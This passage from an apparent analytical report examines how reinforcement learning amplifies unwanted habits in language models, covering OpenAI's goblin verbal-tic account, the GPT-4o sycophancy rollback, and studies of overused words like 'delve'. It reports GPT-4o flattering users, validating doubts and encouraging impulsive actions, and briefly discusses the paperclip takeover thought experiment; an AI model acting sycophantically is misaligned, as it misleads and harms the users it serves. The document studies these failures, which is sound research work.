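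Loss of variety also makes it harder to remove a feature that has already spread. Suppose raters turn against "notably" and each round lowers its log-odds by 0.5. If 90% of answers contain the word, its share falls below 50% after five rounds. If 99.9% contain it, this takes 14 rounds, assuming the policy still produces enough answers without the word for training to work. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers include one without the word.

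Petrenko and colleagues tested whether collapsed policies can still learn. They trained Qwen3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, and then on the other. Models first trained with GRPO, which removed nearly 90% of their entropy, did much worse on the second task than models first trained with methods that preserved entropy. This held in both orders, averaged over three runs. The experiment tested learning new skills rather than unlearning a habit, but unlearning also depends on finding alternatives. Lost entropy could therefore also explain why Wolf and colleagues' continued policies failed to recover.

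In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, a model got stuck writing overlong answers for a related reason. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Clip-Cov, scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95% to 1%. Nearly every answer now failed and earned the same reward, so training had almost no signal for shortening them. Accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run, even though Clip-Cov was designed to preserve entropy.

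None of these studies retrained a reward model on a collapsed policy's answers, so the effect on the coupling k is unknown. Even without mixed pairs, a preference could still grow if developers built each reward model from the latest policy. Keeping entropy high preserves the alternatives that raters need to reject a habit, but it also gives a slight preference more variation to act on. KL-Cov, one method for keeping entropy high, measures its penalty from the policy that generated the current batch. This reference moves during training, so the penalty does not limit how far a habit can spread over many updates.

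## Reports from deployed systems

Developers occasionally explain how a released model came to have an unwanted behavior. The most detailed explanation so far is OpenAI's April 2026 account of why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Soon after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

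For a rare word, a 175% rise multiplies the odds by about 2.75. In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 10, one round multiplies the odds of "notably" by almost the same factor. OpenAI did not find the 175% rise especially alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4 brought a much larger increase in mentions of "goblin". ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. But mentions seemed to increase with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

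OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers that models gave to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward for sounding Nerdy was higher for answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the gap. The answers differed in other words too, so the reward may have favored playful answers, which happened to mention goblins more often. Under the covariance formula, the creature words become more common in both cases.

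OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions. The same policy produces both kinds of answer, so an update meant for one can change the other.

The released models show a less even spread. OpenAI's chart compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
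| --- | --- |
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | fell |

If the habit had transferred fully, the default personality would also have mentioned goblins about 40 times as often as before. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. Other training may have suppressed the word outside the Nerdy setting, or the prompts OpenAI tracked during training may have differed from users' prompts.

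### The route through finetuning data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain creature words. The model then produces these words more often. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised finetuning, which makes the words still more likely to appear. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were relevant.

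This loop can amplify a word without any change in the reward, because the reused answers make the next model start out using the word more often. A moving reference has a similar effect. OpenAI says developers may also reuse such answers in preference data, which could affect the next reward model and therefore the coupling k, but it reports finding creature words only in the finetuning data.

A constant preference could also explain the size of the rise. If mentions stayed rare, the 40-fold increase under the Nerdy personality is a rise of 3.7 in log-odds. At β = 10, a reward gap of 0.37, enough to win 59% of otherwise equal comparisons, would produce this rise in one round. With a moving reference, a gap of 0.09 would produce it in four rounds.

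OpenAI's evidence shows that the habit grew and spread to other settings, but not that the reward's preference for it became stronger. OpenAI does not say whether it retrained the Nerdy reward between versions, and it does not report scoring the same pairs of answers with the rewards from successive versions.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is weak evidence that the policy itself changed, because mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any retraining if Nerdy users began to get the same kind of answers as everyone else.

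OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. GPT-5.5 may have picked it up from the finetuning data, but it may also have been trained with the same reward, and OpenAI does not distinguish between these explanations.

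As a stopgap, OpenAI told its coding agent Codex not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", and published a command that removes the instruction. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained with the repairs from the start, so their effect is unknown.

### Goblins and paperclips

In May 2026, some readers argued that the goblins were real evidence for the mechanism behind the paperclip problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI told to make paperclips converts everything it can reach into them. They said both cases involve a narrow reward, a shortcut that satisfies it, and behavior that persists where nobody wanted it. The goblins spread without any planning by the model, so they aren't subject to a common objection to the thought experiment, which is that an AI would avoid improving itself because it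 couldn't be sure of controlling its successors.

The same readers pointed out that goblins were easy to find because anyone can search for a noun, and that a change in how often a model hedges, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to notice. They also claimed that hidden cases are probably far more common, but this is a guess.

The comparison with paperclips is weaker. Bostrom's AI is dangerous because it has a goal, gathers resources for it and has reason to resist interference. These features are deliberately left out of the argument. The remaining claim is that training can reinforce an accidental feature of rewarded answers, and that the feature can appear elsewhere. Confirming this in a widely used system is worthwhile, but the effect is very different from an AI pursuing goblins as a goal. GPT-5.5 had a habit of speech, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests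 that it tried to preserve it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, and it finished the release the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

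OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

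In a hypothetical example, the main signal disfavors agreeing with a user's mistake by 0.2, and user ratings favor it by 0.3. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the combined reward gap is −0.15, and training makes the model less sycophantic. Equal weights change the gap to +0.05, so training makes the model more sycophantic even though neither preference has changed. If OpenAI's explanation is right, its own decisions strengthened the overall preference for agreement, and runaway amplification isn't needed to explain what happened.

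OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. No deployment test measured sycophancy, and the other offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same standard that the new reward signal used. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively.

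Users may be poor judges of sycophancy in general. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated participants made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. If labelers share this preference, retraining on new labels won't remove sycophancy.

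After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat problems with personality, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early testing phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates.

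### Do raters prefer "delve"?

The closest real equivalent of the "notably" example is ChatGPT's overuse of certain words, and researchers have tested whether raters like those words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 per million words between 2020 and 2024. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so training data didn't seem to explain the overuse.

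Juzek and Ward then recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without words such as "delve". Overall, participants had no significant preference. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence and had at most a slight preference for the other words. The test was somewhat biased against the words, because Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT insert them whether or not they suited the abstract.

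Juzek and Ward improved the design in a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had two versions of a small Llama model continue almost 10,000 abstracts. One was the base model and the other had been through finetuning and preference training. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the trained version's. They then had the trained version write many abstracts from the same notes and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had many of the words that training had made more common and the other had few.

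Researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and excluded 187 of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants preferred the abstract with more of the favored words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096, close to the gap assumed for "notably".

The evidence for this preference is weaker than it first appears. A simple test that treats every rating as independent gives p < 0.01, but the ratings aren't independent, because each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The regression's very small reported p-value comes from comparing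 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.

If the preference is real, it could still matter a lot. "Underscore" was 29 times as common in the trained model, a rise of 3.4 in log-odds. A gap of 0.096 would produce this rise in one round at β = 35, or in three or four rounds at β = 10 if the reference is updated after each round. But the gap measures the combined effect of several words, so the gap for any one word is probably smaller. Some of the rise may also come from the other finetuning.

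Raters may turn against a word once they notice it. In the second study, abstracts with many favored words won 54.5% of the time without "nuanced" and 46.6% with it. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, but it fits the earlier reaction to "delve". So k could be negative for a conspicuous word, while less noticeable words keep their small advantage.

Published papers show a similar contrast. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, which is consistent with both changes to the models and growing public awareness. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found words from the "underscore" family in 22.8% of articles from the publisher MDPI in 2025, up from 0.8% in 2021. These counts don't measure what raters prefer, because they also depend on how many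 scientists use language models and which words those scientists edit out.

### When people pick up a model's words

Raters could also come to like a word because they see it often. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar trend before its release.

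From 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below the expected level. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected.

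An experiment with 496 people tested whether a conversation with a chatbot could cause such changes. Participants played a picture-guessing game in which the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary.

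This is the most direct evidence that exposure to a model can shift people's taste in words, which is one possible source of a positive k, but it doesn't provide an estimate of k. Participants chose a label for an object rather than judging which of two answers was better. Their chatbot used the word consistently, whereas a rater might see "notably" in 5% of answers instead of 2%. The test also came only minutes after the exposure.

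"Delve" looks more like a loop that corrected itself. The word spread from ChatGPT to people, people began to avoid it, and newer models then used it less. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models, and they think OpenAI reacted to the word's reputation. It is unclear whether this happened through raters' choices or because OpenAI deliberately suppressed the word, and only the first would be evidence of a negative k.

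### Other cases from 2026

Habits in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to come and go faster than the goblins did. Jadhav (2026) describes a regular pattern in *Claudialect*, in which users notice a verbal tic, file a bug report and start tracking it, and then the tic disappears in the next model. The best known is "You're absolutely right!", which the agent once replied to a user who had only typed "Yes please." If the same preference persisted and each model started from the last, old tics should get stronger instead of disappearing. The turnover is more like the counselling experiment of Baldo and colleagues, in which retraining replaced one set of habits with another. But Jadhav's account is one user's impression, and a new release changes many things at once.

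Wu and colleagues report results from Anthropic's automated audit, which scores models' sycophancy from 1 (least) to 10 (most). Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60, each over about 4,000 test investigations. Sycophancy therefore seems to have fallen slightly between these versions, but the scores don't measure how common it is in ordinary conversations.

The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, found that the model sometimes made the same tool call several times in one response, and replaced it three days later with a new version under the same name. Anyone tracking the model's habits over that period could have mistaken the replacement for a change within a single model.

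Newer models also swear more. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject for Vals: "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves". A reward could have caused the increase, but so could the longer and harder tasks developers now give models, on which they get stuck more often.

### What developers' accounts leave out

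OpenAI reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175%, but does not say how common the word was before. A rise from 2 to 5.5 mentions per million responses and a rise from 2% to 5.5% of responses are both increases of 175%. In the first case, most users would never see the word, and a reward model would have few comparisons containing it to learn from.

OpenAI also inferred the causes after the fact. The audit of the Nerdy reward is convincing evidence that the reward contributed to the model's mentions of goblins, but the direct test would be to repeat the training without that reward and count the mentions. For GPT-4o, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

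First explanations can be incomplete. OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o did not mention that several changes might have combined to cause the problem, and the programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second post as much more thorough and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

These cases are also a biased sample, because users had noticed both habits before OpenAI explained them. A preference that slowly made answers more confident or subtly more agreeable might never prompt an investigation. Outsiders can count words in a model's answers, but only the developer can check how training rewarded them. Even for visible habits, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements in the newest models from eight developers.
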